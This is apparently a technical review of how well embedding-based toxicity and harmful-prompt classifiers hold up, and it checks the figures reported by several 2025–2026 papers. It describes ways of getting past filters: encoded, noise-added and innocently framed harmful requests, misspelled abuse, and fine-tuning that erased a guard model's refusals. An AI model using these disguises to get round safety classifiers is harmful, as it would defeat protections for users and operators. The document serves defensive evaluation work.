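Embedding drift is a change in the embeddings of unchanged texts, for instance after an update to the encoder. It affects a classifier more than a search engine. The contrastive loss depends only on similarities between vectors, so rotating every embedding in the same way would not change it. A search engine that re-encoded its passages with the rotated encoder would return the same results, but a frozen classifier would fail because its weights were fitted to the old coordinates. Two equally good encoders may therefore need different classifiers.

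Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how much embedding drift a toxicity classifier tolerates. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites. They computed embeddings with two Qwen language models and scaled them to length one. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments, then altered the embeddings of the 2,000 test comments while keeping the classifier fixed.

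Sahoo and colleagues mainly measured AUC, here the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It started between 0.85 and 0.90. Noise of size 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%, but noise of size 0.028 lowered it to 0.4975, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. They call these silent failures, because someone who monitors only the average confidence would see little wrong.

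Drift can reverse a classifier's decision without lowering its confidence, regardless of the details of the experiment. Logistic regression turns a score of 2 into 88% confidence that a comment is toxic. If drift moves the score to −2, the classifier is 88% confident that the comment is harmless, because confidence depends on the score's distance from zero.

#### How large the noise was

Sahoo and colleagues equate noise of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree, and describe it as 2% of the embedding's length. Their appendix describes something much larger. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, so with 896 coordinates the noise vector has a length of about

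$$\sigma\sqrt{d}=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$$

The noise is 60% as long as the embedding and turns it by about 31 degrees. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation multiplies $\sigma^2$ by 896, which confirms that $\sigma$ was meant as the noise in each coordinate. The failure supposed to happen at 1 or 2 degrees actually happens somewhere between 17 and 40 degrees.

It is also hard to explain why the failure is so sharp. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, noise widens both curves without moving their centres, so AUC should decline gradually. The fourth column below shows this predicted decline, calculated from a starting value of 0.88 and a loss of 5% at a noise level of 0.01, the most that Sahoo and colleagues allow.

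| Noise per coordinate | Angle | Cosine similarity | AUC expected | AUC reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.96 | 0.84 | less than 5% below the start |
| 0.02 | 31° | 0.86 | 0.76 | near chance |
| 0.028 | 40° | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 72° | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Sahoo and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for a collapse either. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a noise level of 0.02 and say that classification drops to chance below about 3. Their ratio compares squared values, so the score is about 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise of that size would change the sign of about 5% of such scores, far fewer than the roughly half needed to reduce a classifier to chance.

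The results for a second kind of drift are more doubtful. This drift adds one fixed vector of length $\sigma$ to every embedding, and here 0.02 does correspond to about 1 degree. But it shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the order of the comments hardly changes, and AUC depends only on that order. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.52 at maximum strength for all three kinds of drift, including this one and a rotation. The experiment may have done something that the printed formulas don't describe. Until someone repeats it, its threshold of 1% to 2% is not a useful guide for developers.

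#### Instruction tuning and model size

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. They compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly two groups form separate clusters, was 0.245 for the base model and 0.198 for the tuned one. However, the difference could come from size as easily as from tuning. A fair comparison would use the base and tuned versions of the same model.

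At maximum drift, AUC reportedly fell by 39.2% for the base model and 41.2% for the tuned one. Both classifiers were close to chance by then, so the larger fall may only mean that the tuned model's classifier started with a higher AUC. If both ended at 0.50, the base model's classifier started at 0.82 and the tuned model's at 0.85, which would count against the claim that the tuned model was harder to classify.

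#### Real updates

All of this drift is simulated. Sahoo and colleagues say that real updates may look different, and they list the typical size of drift in production as an open question. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* measured a real change in three language models built to detect harmful content. Further training on entirely harmless data reduced the refusal rate of one, Granite Guardian, from 85% to 0%, and all its outputs became ambiguous. A measure of similarity between its internal representations before and after the training fell to zero. Ordinary training can evidently change a model's representations drastically, but because the guard model was retrained, the result doesn't show how a separate frozen classifier would have performed on the new vectors.

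A developer can check for drift without new labels by encoding a stored set of texts with both versions of the encoder and counting how many of the classifier's decisions change. The count doesn't show which decisions were right, so it still makes sense to keep a labelled test set for every update, as Sahoo and colleagues advise. They also recommend retraining the classifier after each update. This takes little computing for a logistic regression on a few thousand texts, but the developer needs to have kept the texts as well as their vectors.

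A developer who uses a separate encoder can also keep the old version of that encoder. This is harder with a probe that reads the main language model's activations, because the main model is then the encoder, and the developer would have to keep the old model.

A developer who replaced SimCSE with the more robust RobustSentEmbed would have to retrain every classifier built on SimCSE. LEAF avoids much of this problem by training the new encoder to produce vectors close to the old encoder's. For an unedited news text, the squared distance between the old and new vectors was still 6.8, which is a distance of about 2.6. A linear classifier would keep its decision on any text whose vector moved this far, as long as the old vector was farther than that from the decision boundary.

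### Unfamiliar prompts

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a filter for prompts sent to a language model. It uses BGE-small, a sentence encoder with 33 million parameters, and one of seven small classifiers. The encoder takes about 35 milliseconds per prompt and the fastest classifier takes about 2. Ahmed and colleagues quote 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies prompts, but that figure comes from different hardware.

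The training set has 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests. The test set has 2,568 harmful prompts from three other sources and 2,000 more harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The best classifier, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, flags a prompt if the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues report that it caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, and that 95.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful.

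Those figures probably don't come from the test set described. Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 86.0%, a precision of 96.3% and an accuracy of 91.2% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. On a test set of 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, that recall and precision would give an accuracy of 90.3%. They give 91.2% if the test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, which has 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts. The figures for the other six classifiers also fit those proportions. This suggests that the collection was split at random, so the classifiers had trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts. Ahmed and colleagues themselves call the results in-distribution.

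Even the test set as described would have a weakness, because about 31% of its harmful prompts are in Bengali, while all the harmless ones come from AlpacaEval, which is in English. A classifier could get every Bengali prompt right by flagging all Bengali text.

#### Three further families

Ahmed and colleagues then tested the best classifier on three kinds of disguised prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts tested | Detected at threshold 0.25 | Detected at threshold 0.03 | Average estimated probability |
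|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with added noise | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Encoded request | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Request in a harmless-looking frame | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

The result for encoded prompts depends on a preprocessing step, in which a small program looks for encoded passages and decodes them before the text reaches the encoder. Without this step, the classifier caught only 7% of these prompts. Like the claim normalization that Magomere and colleagues tested, decoding changes the input rather than the encoder, and it works only for encodings that the developer has anticipated.

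Detection of the framed prompts depended on the threshold, falling from 100% at 0.03 to 75% at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and 0% at 0.07. Ahmed and colleagues found 0.03 by trying thresholds on these same 60 prompts, so the 100% rate may not hold for new ones. They also write that most of these prompts had probabilities between 0.019 and 0.023, which can't be right if all 60 reached 0.03.

The samples are also small. A classifier that catches 60 out of 60 prompts could still have a true miss rate as high as about 6%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

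Ahmed and colleagues say that the lower threshold causes no false alarms, because none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts had a probability above 0.027. This contradicts their main results. A precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 implies that the classifier flagged about 5% of harmless prompts, and lowering the threshold can't reduce that share. For logistic regression, they directly report a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

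Most prompts in ordinary use are harmless, so even a 5.4% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, the logistic regression, which catches 94.7% of harmful prompts, would flag about 95 of them along with 535 harmless ones. Only 15% of the flagged prompts would be harmful. Ahmed and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or a slower language model, which gives up some of the speed.

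#### Leaving out whole datasets

Another problem with Reflex-Guard's training data is that every harmful prompt comes from one source and every harmless prompt from another. The classifier can score well by learning to recognize AlpacaEval requests, without learning anything about harm. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this kind of shortcut matters.

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, from office emails to attempts to make a language model break its rules. The classifier was a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. This is the same design as a classifier built on sentence embeddings, with one frozen vector per text and a small classifier on top, although the vectors don't come from a contrastive encoder.

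AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out. For three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The averages combine very different results across datasets and models. When the classifier had not trained on other prompts from the test dataset, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. In the same comparison, the false-alarm rate on the Enron emails, which are all harmless, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The classifier built on Llama detected 98.9% of prompts in a dataset of attacks on AI agents, while the one built on a small Qwen model detected none.

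A separate classifier using the same values could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the vectors that best identified the dataset, to see whether the harm classifier would do better without them. It did 1.75 points worse, which suggests that those directions also carry information about harm.

None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. One of them, sometimes called adversarial training, has little in common with RobustSentEmbed's method of the same name. It trains a network so that a second network can't tell which dataset a text came from, and it doesn't search for damaging perturbations. Fomin doesn't rule out that better settings would help.

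Testing a classifier on prompts from the same source as its training data is a weaker test, but it is still common. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a classifier on Llama's last layer and tested it on a random tenth of the same set of prompts. Such a test can show that the vectors contain useful information, but not how well the classifier will do on prompts from other sources.

Using a complete language model as the classifier doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten such models on 1,445 prompts. The best, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 that the study added. Accuracy fell by only 6.5 points for Granite Guardian with 5 billion parameters. Young suspects that some models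 had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since many of them present a harmful request as research or business, which would explain part of the drop.

Fomin's test and Young's both use fixed sets of prompts. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally do better than such tests suggest.

### Edited comments and RobustSentEmbed

People who post abuse often change the spelling to get past a filter, so researchers have studied how toxicity detectors handle edited text. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) reports that earlier detectors relied heavily on particular words and failed under simple edits. Some developers responded by training on edited comments, but *ContiGuard* (2026) points out that this usually covers a fixed list of edits, while users keep inventing new ones. Its method updates the detector as new kinds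 of edits appear, and its experiments cover nine kinds. Similarly, Tamber and colleagues found that in search, training against one kind of manipulation often gave little protection against another.

Contrastive adversarial training might do better here because it needs no list of edits. But no published study appears to have built a safety classifier on RobustSentEmbed or a similar encoder. Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran text attacks on seven tasks, none of which involves toxic comments or harmful prompts, and they attacked fine-tuned encoders rather than frozen ones.

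Contrastive training could help or hurt a safety classifier. Misspellings and synonyms should move the embeddings less. But if the training also makes the encoder less sensitive to meaning, "You are stupid" and "You are not stupid" will lie closer together, leaving the classifier less room for a boundary between them.

Civil Comments would be enough for a first test. A developer could freeze SimCSE, USCAL and RobustSentEmbed, train a logistic regression on each, and edit the comments that all three classify correctly. If $s$ is a comment's score before the edit and $s'$ its score afterwards, the share of the margin that the edit uses up is

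$$r=\frac{s-s'}{s}$$

The decision changes if $r$ is greater than 1. An edit that lowers a score from 2 to 0.5 uses up 75% of the margin, and one that lowers it to −1 uses up 150%. Because $r$ is a ratio, shrinking all of an encoder's distances does not lower it. For misspellings, a good encoder would keep $r$ well below 1. For edits that turn a toxic comment into a harmless one, or the reverse, $r$ should be above 1. People would have to check which group each edit belongs in.
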